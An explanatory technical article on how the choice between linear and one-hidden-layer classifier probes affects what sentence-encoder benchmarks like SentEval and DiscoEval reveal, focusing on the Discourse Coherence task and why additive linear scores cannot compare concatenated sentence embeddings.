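# Why linear probes can underestimate what sentence encoders know: classifier capacity and discourse benchmarks

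## Sentence encoders, probes and the choice of classifier

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence of any length into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the sentence's embedding. Researchers cannot tell what information an embedding contains by inspecting it, so they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentence from the embedding alone. They use the probe's accuracy as a measure of what the embedding contains, but that accuracy also depends on the classifier. A linear classifier, the simplest choice, can score close to chance on a property that a slightly larger classifier predicts noticeably better from the same embedding. In one 2019 test of whether six sentences belong together, adding a single hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy from 52.0% to 61.0% without any change to the encoder.

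### From sentence to vector

The simplest encoder gives each word its own vector and averages the vectors, which discards word order. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) compares this method with a more elaborate one. In the second method, developers train a network to compress a sentence into one vector and then use that vector to rebuild the sentence, translate it or predict the neighbouring sentences. They then discard the half of the network that produces the output and keep the half that makes the vector. Many current encoders start instead from a large language model, which developers train further to output useful vectors.

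People use embeddings to search, to classify texts, and to find documents for a chatbot to use in its answers (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *MMTEB*). Language models that generate text have not replaced them. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models on 37 tasks. The best language model averaged 77.6 and cost about $154 for one pass through the benchmark, while the best embedding model averaged 77.2 and cost about $0.11. The embedding models did better on classification.

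### Training and scoring a probe

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether a sentence's embedding records its tense. They took sentences from a corpus of books, labelled each one past or present according to its main verb, and ran them through an encoder. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the vector, using 100,000 sentences, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 new ones. No main-verb form appeared in both sets, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

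The encoder is frozen throughout, so training changes only the classifier's parameters. If training also changed the encoder, a good score might only show that the encoder can be trained to encode tense. With a frozen encoder, any information the classifier uses to tell past from present must already be in the vectors.

A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. Chance accuracy is the score from guessing without looking at the vector, which is 50% for tense because half the sentences are past and half present. When the classes are unequal, the usual baseline is to always predict the most common class, which gave 20.1% on Adi and colleagues' eight-class sentence-length task.

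But beating chance is not a demanding test. An encoder that Conneau and colleagues had trained on English–French translation scored 87.8% on tense with a linear probe, the same as a plain average of word vectors. Word order hardly matters for this task because the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. Belinkov (2021) uses the same figure in his survey *Probing Classifiers* when he asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and compared with what.

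### Logistic regression and the hidden layer

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For a question with two answers it computes

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the embedding and w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total, w·x + b, into a number p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of "past". p exceeds one half exactly when the total is positive. Each number in the embedding contributes to the total separately, so raising the seventh number by one always changes the total by the seventh weight, whatever the other numbers are.

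A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts at least one layer of intermediate units between the input and the output. With one such hidden layer the formula becomes

p = sigmoid(v·g(Wx + c) + b)

Each row of the matrix W holds one hidden unit's weights, like w above. The vector c holds the units' constants, g is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, and v weights the results. A common choice for g is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This classifier is more powerful than logistic regression only because of g. Without g, v·(Wx + c) + b rearranges into (Wᵀv)·x + (v·c + b), which is logistic regression's single list of weights and a constant.

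In a toy case, the embedding is a single number x, distributed symmetrically around zero, and the answer is "yes" whenever x is above 1 or below −1, which happens half the time. Although x determines the answer, a linear classifier can only split the number line at one point, and the best split is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression does no better than chance, because the symmetry of the data drives its weight to zero. A network with two hidden units can classify every case correctly, because ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) is positive when the answer is "yes" and zero otherwise.

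Adi and colleagues were surprised to find that averaged word vectors predict sentence length with an accuracy of 45% to 65%. They believe this is largely because the average of many word vectors tends to lie nearer to zero than the average of a few. A linear probe cannot compute a vector's distance from zero, because that distance is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and the probe only takes weighted sums of the entries themselves.

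On an embedding of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters, while an MLP with 200 hidden units has about 820,000. With more parameters, the MLP needs more examples to train well and has far more capacity to memorise them.

### Tasks that need more than one sentence

Tense is a property of a single sentence, but other properties belong to a discourse, which Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, define as a coherent, structured group of sentences. Discourse tasks test for a sentence's role in such a group or for how the sentences relate. Their benchmark, DiscoEval, has seven groups of these tasks.

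One discourse task is to decide whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order. In an example from a scientific abstract, one sentence begins "These functions include" and the other says that the paper will explore "potential regulatory functions". Each sentence is fine by itself, but judging the order requires both, because "These functions" refers back to something the other sentence introduces. Another task is to identify the relation expressed by a connecting word that has been removed from between two sentences, such as the contrast expressed by "But". A few discourse tasks need only one sentence. For example, whether a sentence comes from a paper's abstract can often be guessed from its wording.

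The encoder processes each sentence separately, so no embedding reflects a comparison between sentences. The simplest way to give the classifier several embeddings is to concatenate them into one long input. Researchers can also add interaction features, which are computed from two embeddings jointly, such as their element-wise product or absolute difference. These features perform part of the comparison before the classifier starts. Chen and colleagues added both features when the task was to identify the relation between two sentences, but for the six-sentence test they supplied only the six vectors.

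### SentEval and the habit of simple classifiers

DiscoEval took its general design from SentEval, a toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) released to make results for sentence encoders comparable. Research groups had been testing their encoders on similar datasets but with their own preprocessing, classifiers and settings. Many of the datasets were small, so minor differences in set-up could produce very different results. SentEval fixed one collection of tasks and one procedure. The user supplies a function that returns embeddings, and the toolkit trains the classifiers and reports the scores.

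SentEval offers logistic regression or an MLP with one hidden layer, but users who want results comparable with the published ones should, according to its instructions, set the number of hidden units to zero. This seemed harmless at the time, since Conneau and Kiela saw no improvement from an MLP for the two encoders with the longest embeddings, of 4,096 and 4,800 numbers. And for tasks that asked whether one sentence follows from another, SentEval gave the classifier the product and absolute difference of the two embeddings as well as the embeddings themselves, so even a linear classifier had interaction features.

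Later researchers continued to use logistic regression. Chen and colleagues tried classifiers with hidden layers across DiscoEval, but the results were noisier because they depended more on how well the classifier trained. They kept logistic regression for every task except the six-sentence one. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (2022) adopts the SentEval procedure for the same reason. MTEB, the benchmark behind today's main public ranking of embedding models, still measures classification by the accuracy of a fitted logistic regression, according to *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026). *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) confirms that the embeddings stay frozen during fitting. El Assadi and colleagues instead classified each text by the labels of its nearest neighbours.

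A fixed, simple classifier makes good sense for ranking encoders, because every encoder is tested the same way and little of the score depends on how skillfully someone tuned the classifier. The case for simplicity is much weaker when the score is used to judge what a particular vector contains or lacks.

### Two readings of a score

Researchers can read a probe's accuracy as evidence that the embedding contains the information or that the information is easy to extract. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, treat these as separate research goals, feature predictability and feature usability, and recommend different probes for each. Much of the early literature did not distinguish them. Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property, it is not encoded in the embedding, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".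 The qualification shifts the claim from presence to usability. Belinkov similarly found that papers across the field often left "quality", "readability" and "usability" undefined.

If the only question is whether an embedding contains some information, the most powerful probe available is the best choice, because a weaker one might miss it. But we then learn very little about the encoder from the result, since the text of a sentence already contains everything that anyone could work out from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the embedding preserves the text without loss, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. Neuroscientists, who trained classifiers on brain recordings before anyone probed neural networks this way, call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder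 could identify objects from signals in the eye, but that would not show that the eye recognises objects.

Ease of extraction avoids this difficulty, and linear probes became the usual way to test it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives the neuroscientific rationale: if a linear decoder can recover a piece of information, a single downstream neuron could too, and such information counts as "explicit". The same paper acknowledges that a linear decoder may miss information in a more complex format. Linear decodability is also only a rough guide to whether information is usable. Ivanova and colleagues note that most of the steps between layers of a language network are nonlinear, so a later layer may easily use information that a linear probe cannot find. Conversely, *Beyond linear regression* (2022) warns that because a linear decoder pools every neuron in a brain region,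 it can pick out features that no actual downstream neuron could read.

A weak probe can miss information that the encoder captures, and its low score then makes the encoder look worse than it is. A strong probe can learn the task from the training labels with little help from the encoder, so that its high score is wrongly credited to the encoder. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which error has occurred, if any.

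### The early case for each classifier

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, made the best-known early case for linear probes, working with networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures a layer without influencing the model. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to put information into a form it can use, and a linear probe measures their progress. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, but they present it in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside the same picture as a page of raw computer code. The code holds more information,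 but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Linear probes are also practical because fitting them is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

The argument for MLPs was that useful properties may be encoded nonlinearly. For this reason, Conneau and colleagues made their training sets large enough to train classifiers with many parameters. Hewitt and Liang judged that by 2019 MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones. Defenders of MLP probes added that the two kinds tended to show similar trends. Belinkov calls the evidence for that somewhat anecdotal and notes that rankings can flip under selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

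The worry about nonlinear encoding has since proved justified for some properties. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from language models, including days of the week arranged in a circle. It also lists many properties that are represented linearly. It concludes that a claim of linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location within the model, the definition of the property and the dataset.

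## The Discourse Coherence task: 52% without a hidden layer, 61% with one

A linear probe can also fail when the answer depends on how several embeddings relate to one another. Discourse Coherence, the six-sentence task in DiscoEval, is an example. Chen and colleagues tested one encoder on it with two classifiers, and the score was 52% without a hidden layer and 61% with one.

### The seven tasks

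The labels for DiscoEval's first four tasks come automatically from how people arrange text. The other three tasks use corpora that annotators labelled by hand.

- **Sentence Position:** one of five consecutive sentences has moved to the front, and the classifier predicts where it belongs.
- **Binary Sentence Ordering:** the classifier decides whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order.
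- **Discourse Coherence:** the classifier decides whether six sentences form a coherent passage.
- **Sentence Section Prediction:** the classifier decides whether a sentence comes from a scientific paper's abstract.
- **Explicit relations:** the classifier names the relation that a deleted connecting word expressed. The examples come from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a corpus with labels for how pieces of text relate.
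- **Implicit relations:** the corpus is the same, but the writer used no connecting word. There are 11 possible relations.
- **Discourse tree relations:** the classifier names the relation between two parts of a text, out of 18 kinds, using a corpus that breaks each text down into a tree.

### Making one item

Suppose an encyclopedia article about a lighthouse contains these six sentences in a row:

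1. The town built the lighthouse in 1860.
2. Its lamp burned whale oil.
3. The keepers carried the oil up 112 steps.
4. A storm destroyed the wooden lamp room in 1891.
5. The town replaced it with an iron one.
6. The iron room still stands.

The unaltered passage is an item labelled "coherent". To make an incoherent item, Chen and colleagues replace one sentence with a sentence from another document. They pick the position at random from the second to the fifth, so the new sentence always has an original sentence on either side. If the fourth sentence becomes "The harbour closed to passenger ships in 1974", the passage still seems to be about the coast, but "it" in the fifth sentence now appears to mean the harbour, which can't be replaced with an iron one. Half of all items contain a replacement sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

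The items come from Wikipedia and from a chat channel where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other with technical problems. For Wikipedia passages, Chen and colleagues took the intruder from an article with overlapping Wikipedia categories, to make it harder to spot. The chat channel carries several conversations at once. A coherent chat item is six messages from one conversation, and an intruder is a message from a different one.

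*DiscoEval Benchmark Datasets*, the description accompanying a public copy of the data, lists 10,000 training, 4,000 validation and 4,000 test items for the Wikipedia part. The chat part has 5,816, 1,834 and 2,418, respectively.

### Two classifiers on the same vectors

The encoder in the comparison is Chen and colleagues' own baseline. It is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions and averages its internal states into a vector of 2,400 numbers. They trained it on Wikipedia to predict, from one sentence's vector, which words appear in the previous and next sentences, and then froze its weights.

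Concatenating the six vectors for each item gives an input of 14,400 numbers. Logistic regression on this input scored 52.0%. When Chen and colleagues added a hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units, the score rose to 61.0%.

Someone who knew the answers to 4% of the items and tossed a coin for the rest would score 52% on average. To score 61%, they would have to know 22% of the answers. The hidden layer therefore makes a big difference, but the result is still poor.

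Chen and colleagues conclude that the task needs "more complex comparison and inference among input sentences". The claim about comparison is well supported. A linear classifier on concatenated vectors adds up a separate contribution from each sentence, so it can use only clues that a sentence carries by itself, and these apparently raised accuracy only about two points above chance. The other nine points must come from combining numbers nonlinearly, most plausibly numbers from different sentences. It is much less clear whether the classifier also performs inference, since it might only be detecting whether the sentences share a topic.

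### How firm is the gain?

Chen and colleagues report one score for each classifier and no repeated runs, but the test set sizes allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 61%, that is 0.77 points for the 4,000 Wikipedia items and 0.99 points for the 2,418 chat items. The published score appears to be the unweighted average of the two domain scores, because BERT-Large's 65.1 and 54.2 average to its overall 59.6 within rounding. The standard error of that average is half of √(0.77² + 0.99²), or about 0.63 points, and nearly the same at 52%.

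If the errors of the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.9 points, and the nine-point gain would be about ten times that. The linear classifier's score is two points above chance, or about three standard errors, so that difference is probably real too.

Training adds a second kind of error, because a network's score depends on its random starting weights. Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, reused DiscoEval's code and ran the evaluation ten times with different random seeds. Their Discourse Coherence scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They used another encoder, which read the sentences in pairs, so the standard deviation may be different here, but it would have to be many times larger to cast doubt on a nine-point gain.

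Both scores come from test items, so memorising the training set would not raise them, although the classifier with a hidden layer is large enough to do so easily. With 14,400 inputs and 2,000 units, the hidden layer has 28.8 million weights, trained on at most 10,000 items. Even for BERT-Large, whose embeddings have only 1,024 numbers, it has about 12.3 million weights.

The linear classifier also had enough weights to memorise the training data. It has 14,400, more than the number of training items, and a linear classifier with more weights than items can usually fit any set of labels. So logistic regression failed because the rules it can express do not hold for new passages, not because it had too few parameters to fit the training data.

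The main limitation of this comparison is that Chen and colleagues published both scores for only one encoder, the baseline. They write that accuracy on the task was low "with all models" unless they used a hidden layer, but for BERT and the others they report only the score with the hidden layer, so readers can't tell how much the layer improved accuracy for those encoders.

The 61.0% may itself underestimate what the embeddings encode. The network has to learn how to compare six long vectors from a few thousand labelled passages, and nothing in the input marks numbers 1, 2,401 and 4,801 as the same feature of three different sentences. More data, or a classifier with the comparison built in, might reach higher accuracy with the same embeddings.

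### Linear classifiers for the other tasks

Although a hidden layer helped a lot here, Chen and colleagues got noisier results with hidden layers on the other tasks, which is a reasonable argument against using one throughout a benchmark. Most of the differences between their own training methods are smaller than two points, and a classifier whose score varied by two points would hide them.

Iter and colleagues' repeated runs give no sign that the hidden layer in Discourse Coherence made results less stable. The standard deviation on that task was 0.3, the same as on Sentence Position, which has no hidden layer. Results varied more on the two Penn Discourse Treebank tasks, which use a linear classifier, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6 points. These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that hidden layers are stable.

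A linear classifier can also look adequate on a discourse task because much of the task can be done without comparing sentences. On Sentence Position, where guessing scores 20%, the baseline scored 47.3% with all five sentences. When Chen and colleagues gave it only the sentence to be placed, the baseline still scored 43.2%. Opening sentences, for example, are often recognizable on their own. The other four sentences added 4.1 points, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much more a hidden layer would have extracted from them.

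Chen and colleagues kept the linear classifier where its scores were usable and replaced it where they were near chance, so the choice of classifier depended partly on the scores. This is sensible benchmark design, but it means the Discourse Coherence scores measure something slightly different from the other scores, and averaging them all into one number for each encoder mixes the two.

Chen and colleagues explain in a note in the project's code repository that the version of the paper published at the EMNLP conference in November 2019 had used a 2,000-unit hidden layer for Section Prediction "by mistake". They removed the layer and reran the task. They also regenerated the Sentence Position data, in which the surrounding sentences had been shuffled, so the scores changed on two of the seven tasks.

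Comparing the scores from before and after the mistake was corrected would show how much the same hidden layer helps on Section Prediction, where the classifier receives a single embedding and has nothing to compare it with. The repository lists only the corrected scores. Two different encoders, InferSent and DisSent, both score exactly 62.2% on the task, while every other encoder scores between 77% and 81%. The two may share a real weakness, or the linear classifier may have trained badly on both.

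### A small encoder level with BERT-Large

The corrected accuracies, in per cent, for the baseline and six existing encoders are below. Skip-thought was trained to reconstruct neighbouring sentences, InferSent to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, and DisSent to predict the connecting word between two sentences. ELMo and BERT are language models from 2018, and BERT-Large is the larger of two versions of BERT.

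| Task | Baseline | BERT-Large | BERT-Base | ELMo | Skip-thought | InferSent | DisSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 47.3 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Ordering | 63.8 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Coherence | 61.0 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| Section | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Explicit | 36.5 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 42.2 |
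| Implicit | 39.1 | 43.6 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 40.2 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Tree | 56.7 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Average | 54.6 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 52.9 |

BERT-Large beats the baseline by 2.4 to 7.8 points on six of the seven tasks but trails it by 1.4 points on Discourse Coherence. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the two may well be tied. Even a tie would need explaining, because BERT-Large is a much larger model and leads on every other task.

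Part of the explanation may be how the two encoders were trained. The baseline had to predict the words of neighbouring sentences from one sentence's vector, so the vector has to contain some information about what is likely to surround that sentence, and a classifier can compare this information with the other five vectors. BERT was also trained to judge whether two passages belong together, but it processed both at once, so it could compare them internally without storing anything in a single sentence's vector for later comparison. Skip-thought is a problem for this explanation because it was trained on neighbouring sentences much as the baseline was and scored only 55.2%, though it also differed in training on novels and having vectors twice as long.

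The way Chen and colleagues extracted BERT's vectors may also have put it at a disadvantage. They averaged the vector for a special marker at the start of the sentence across all of BERT's layers. In their layer-by-layer analysis of BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, the best layer for a DiscoEval task was 8.9 on average, so averaging all the layers includes many that are worse. The resulting vectors also work poorly when compared directly. When Chen and colleagues tested how well the similarity between two embeddings matched human ratings of similarity in meaning, with no trained classifier, BERT-Large reached a correlation of 43.6 out of 100. The baseline reached 57.8, and ELMo, which also did well on Discourse Coherence, reached 60.9. InferSent is an exception to this pattern, because it had the highest correlation, 63.4, but scored 56.3% on Discourse Coherence.

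Vector length could also matter. Skip-thought's vectors have 4,800 numbers and InferSent's have 4,096, so the hidden layer has 57.6 million and 49.2 million weights, respectively, to fit on the same few thousand items. Both encoders scored well below the baseline. But BERT-Base, which has the shortest vectors in the table at 768 numbers, did not come first.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. All of them concern how easily a particular classifier, trained on a small dataset, can compare an encoder's vectors, and none requires the baseline to encode more about discourse than BERT-Large does. The scores on this task are also too close to rank the training methods that Chen and colleagues were comparing, since the baseline and its seven variants all scored between 59.9% and 61.0%.

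### Human scores and the Ubuntu half

To see how well a person could do, Chen and colleagues gave a native English speaker 50 items from each domain. The speaker got 98% right on Wikipedia and 74% on the Ubuntu chats. BERT-Large scored 65.1% and 54.2%.

The chat figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 50 items. With 37 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%. The Wikipedia figure, 49 out of 50, is less uncertain, with an interval from roughly 90% to just under 100%.

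The same speaker also did Sentence Position and Sentence Ordering, and the paper's overall human scores for these two tasks look swapped. The three domain scores for Sentence Position are 84, 76 and 94, which average 84.7, but the table lists 77.3. For Sentence Ordering they are 64, 72 and 96, which average 77.3, but the table lists 84.7. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the DiscoEval work, reprints the same figures. Going by the domain scores, the human lead over BERT-Large in Sentence Ordering shrinks from 15.4 points to 8.0. On the Wikipedia part, BERT-Large scored higher than the human, 70.4% to 64%. The overall human score for Discourse Coherence is also slightly off, at 87.0 when the domain scores average 86.0.

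Human scores help locate the cause of a classifier's errors because they show whether the six sentences contain enough information to answer, though not whether the embeddings preserve it. On Wikipedia, the text nearly always contains the answer, so a score of 65% means that the encoder lost the relevant information or the classifier could not extract it. On the chats, the text alone may not be enough to determine the answer.

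Later work supports that reading. In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) trained the whole of ALBERT-xxLarge, a large language model, on the Discourse Coherence data, giving it all the sentences at once. It reached 96.8% on Wikipedia, close to the human score, but stayed near chance on the chats. One of the researchers tried the chat items and found them extremely difficult, because the answers depended much more on expert knowledge of Ubuntu software packages than on coherence.

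Half of the Discourse Coherence score therefore comes from the chats, where even a strong, fully trained model barely beat chance. The average probably understates how much the hidden layer helped on Wikipedia, where the task worked. Chen and colleagues report only the average of the two domains for the baseline. If the baseline with the hidden layer matched BERT-Large's 54.2% on the chats, it must have scored 67.8% on Wikipedia to average 61.0%. If the linear classifier scored 50% on the chats, it must have scored 54% on Wikipedia. Under these assumptions, the hidden layer added about 14 points on Wikipedia and 4 on the chats.

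### Coherence or topic?

An intruding sentence can be detectable because it disrupts the links between sentences, as the harbour sentence does when it leaves "it" without a lamp room to refer to, or because it is about a different subject. A classifier that checked only whether six sentence vectors shared a subject could do fairly well at Discourse Coherence without detecting anything a linguist would call coherence.

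*ALBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the model Shen and colleagues used, describes this problem in BERT's training. BERT learned to tell whether one passage followed another, and the wrong answers came from different documents. Those passages usually changed the topic as well as breaking the sequence, and topic is easier to learn. To test which of the two a model learns, the ALBERT team trained one version on BERT's task and another to tell whether two consecutive passages were in the right order. The version trained on BERT's task scored 90.5% on it but only 52.0% on order, no better than a version with neither kind of training. The version trained on order scored 86.5% on order and 78.9% on BERT's task. The team concluded that training on passages from different documents "ends up modeling only topic shift".

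Discourse Coherence also takes its intruder sentences from other documents. Matching the Wikipedia categories is a partial safeguard, but categories can be very broad. A painter's biography and a goalkeeper's may share several categories because both people were born in the same year and are still alive.

Shen and colleagues built a dataset with stricter rules to test coherence and "not simple topic detection". They took each intruder sentence from one of the ten documents most similar in wording to the original, and where they could, they kept intruders that another language model had failed to detect. ALBERT-xxLarge scored 81.7% on the Wikipedia part of this dataset, 15 points less than on DiscoEval's Wikipedia items. Presumably it scored lower partly because there were fewer easy topic clues. But the stricter rules also produced many intruders that no reader could detect without looking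 up facts, and human accuracy was only 66.6%, so the loss of topic clues can't explain the whole drop.

Chen and colleagues' own results offer a little evidence that the task is not purely a matter of topic. One variant of their baseline also learned to predict the titles of the section and document that a sentence came from, which should make its vectors better at recording topic. Its correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 57.8 to 59.0, but its Discourse Coherence score went from 61.0% to 60.3%, a change well within the error. If the task depended only on topic, the score should have risen at least slightly, though the chat half, where Wikipedia titles are of little use, could have hidden a gain.

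Topic therefore probably accounts for a good part of the 61.0%, so a high score on this task would be weak evidence that an encoder represents discourse. The comparison between the classifiers is still valid, because checking whether six sentences share a topic also requires comparing them. Reliance on topic would make the linear result more striking, because the baseline's embeddings record topic well enough that the similarity between two of them, computed without any training, tracks human judgments of meaning. Logistic regression had six of these embeddings side by side and thousands of labelled examples, but scored only two points above chance.

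## Why a linear classifier cannot compare concatenated vectors

The linear classifier scored only 52.0% on Discourse Coherence because the form of its score rules out any comparison between sentences. Its input is the six embeddings x1 to x6 placed end to end, so its weights split into six lists, w1 to w6, one for each sentence:

s = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5 + w6·x6

This score is additive, so each term depends on only one sentence. The fourth sentence contributes w4·x4 whatever the other five are. The harbour sentence that was out of place in the lighthouse article would contribute the same amount in the same position in an article about harbours.

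*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) describes additive models of text and images as "simply ensembles of unimodal classifiers", and its standard example is a linear model on concatenated text and image features. A linear classifier on six concatenated sentence vectors likewise adds the outputs of six single-sentence classifiers.

### When logistic regression learns nothing

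Suppose that half the items are coherent (y = +1) and half are incoherent (y = −1). Let x stand for the whole concatenated input and w for all its weights. Logistic regression looks for the w and b that minimise the average loss:

L(w, b) = average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)), where s = w·x + b

An item's loss is small when its score is far from zero on the correct side, and large when it is far from zero on the wrong side.

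When w and b are both zero, every score is zero and the classifier gives every item a probability of one half. The slope of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) with respect to s is then −y/2, so the gradient of L with respect to w is the average of −y·x/2. Half the items have y = +1 and half have y = −1, so this average equals −(m₊ − m₋)/4, where m₊ is the mean input of the coherent items and m₋ is the mean input of the incoherent ones. The gradient with respect to b is the average of −y/2, which is zero because the classes are balanced.

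If the two class means are equal, the whole gradient is zero at w = 0. The loss is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a minimum, and no other weights give a lower loss. With w = 0, logistic regression predicts the same probability for every input.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *LEACE*, that if all classes have the same mean input, no linear classifier can do better than the best one that ignores its input. This holds for any number of classes, balanced or not, and any convex loss. The score is linear, so the average score of a class is the score of its average input. Since the loss is convex, replacing every input with its class mean therefore cannot raise the average loss. When the class means are equal, this replacement makes every input identical, so the classifier cannot use its input to lower the loss. For the loss that logistic regression uses, they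 also proved the converse, that the class means must be equal if no linear classifier beats the best one that ignores its input.

The LEACE method applies this theorem by editing embeddings as little as possible while making the class means equal. After Belrose and colleagues applied it to gender in BERT's embeddings of short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

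In Discourse Coherence, the class means are nearly equal by design. The first and last sentences are always original, and each of the four middle positions holds the intruder in a quarter of the incoherent items. At each middle position, the class means therefore differ by only a quarter of the difference between the average intruder and the average original sentence. Those two averages may differ somewhat because Chen and colleagues sampled intruders at random from other articles, so an intruder could be an article's opening sentence. An original middle sentence never is, since it always follows another sentence. Opening sentences are often recognisable, so this could explain part of the two points above chance.

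### Equal means, different spread

The theorem is about loss, and a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance when two classes have the same mean but different spreads. If one class clusters near the mean and the other is more scattered, items far from the mean in any one direction mostly belong to the scattered class, so a cut-off placed there beats chance.

If each class is symmetric about the shared mean, accuracy cannot exceed 75%, because at least half of the class assigned to the side of the cut-off away from the mean lies on the other side. Training a logistic regression does not lead to such a cut-off, because nonzero weights cannot lower the loss.

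### Two sentences and two topics

The smallest example has two sentences and two possible topics, cooking (+1) and sport (−1). The first sentence has topic a and the second has topic b. The passage is coherent when a = b, and all four combinations are equally common.

| a | b | Coherent? | a + b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
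| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |

A linear classifier computes w1a + w2b + c. Its scores for the two coherent passages add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two incoherent ones. To get all four right, it would need a positive total for the coherent pair and a negative total for the incoherent pair, which is impossible because the two totals are equal. It can get three right. For example, the score a + b − 1 is positive only when both sentences are about cooking, so it misclassifies only the passage about sport.

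Logistic regression does not find the line that gets three cases right. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so its weights are zero and its accuracy is at chance. The line has an average loss of 1.00, compared with 0.69 for guessing, because it gives the passage about sport a score of −3 when the score should be positive. The three correct scores are only 1 away from zero, so their lower losses do not offset that error.

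Adding the product ab as a third input solves the problem. With a weight of 1 on the product and 0 on a and b, the score is 1 for coherent passages and −1 for incoherent ones. The absolute difference works just as well here, because ab = 1 − |a − b|.

Two hidden units can also solve the task without the product. One computes ReLU(a + b) and the other ReLU(−a − b), so one responds when both sentences are about cooking and the other when both are about sport. In the notation used earlier for the MLP, the rows of W are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), c is zero, v is (1, 1) and the output bias b is −1. The two units' outputs sum to 2 for a coherent passage and 0 for an incoherent one, so the final score is 1 or −1. DiscoEval's hidden layer uses sigmoid units, which can also separate the two cases. The sum sigmoid(4(a + b − 1)) + sigmoid(4(−a − b − 1)) is about 0.98 for coherent passages and 0.04 for incoherent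 ones.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses the same four-cluster layout to show that two linear classifiers in sequence can succeed where one fails. The first predicts which of the four clusters an item belongs to, and the second predicts the label from that prediction. This works because choosing the highest of four scores is nonlinear.

In the two-topic example, a linear probe could identify either sentence's topic perfectly from that sentence's embedding, but it could not detect the relation between the topics. A better encoder would not help. As long as the encoder processes each sentence separately, the probe's output is a function of the first sentence plus a function of the second, and the argument about totals applies to every such sum. When a task depends entirely on the relation between sentences, chance-level performance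 by a linear probe is therefore no evidence against the encoder.

The same algebra can be used to test what DiscoEval's hidden layer learned. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* replaces a trained model's predictions with those of the closest additive model. If accuracy does not fall, the model did not need interactions to reach it. Running this test on the hidden-layer classifier would show how much of its 61.0% accuracy depends on interactions between sentences.

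### Interaction features in DiscoEval

Chen and colleagues gave the classifier different inputs for different tasks. The element-wise product x1 ⊙ x2 multiplies each number in x1 by the corresponding number in x2.

| Task | Input to the classifier | Hidden layer? | Additive score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence Position | x1, x1 − x2, x1 − x3, x1 − x4, x1 − x5 | no | yes |
| Binary Sentence Ordering | x1, x2, x1 − x2 | no | yes |
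| Discourse Coherence | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5, x6 | yes | no |
| Explicit and implicit relations | x1, x2, x1 ⊙ x2, \|x1 − x2\| | no | no |

The last column is a deduction from the inputs, as are the consequences below for each task. Chen and colleagues did not test them.

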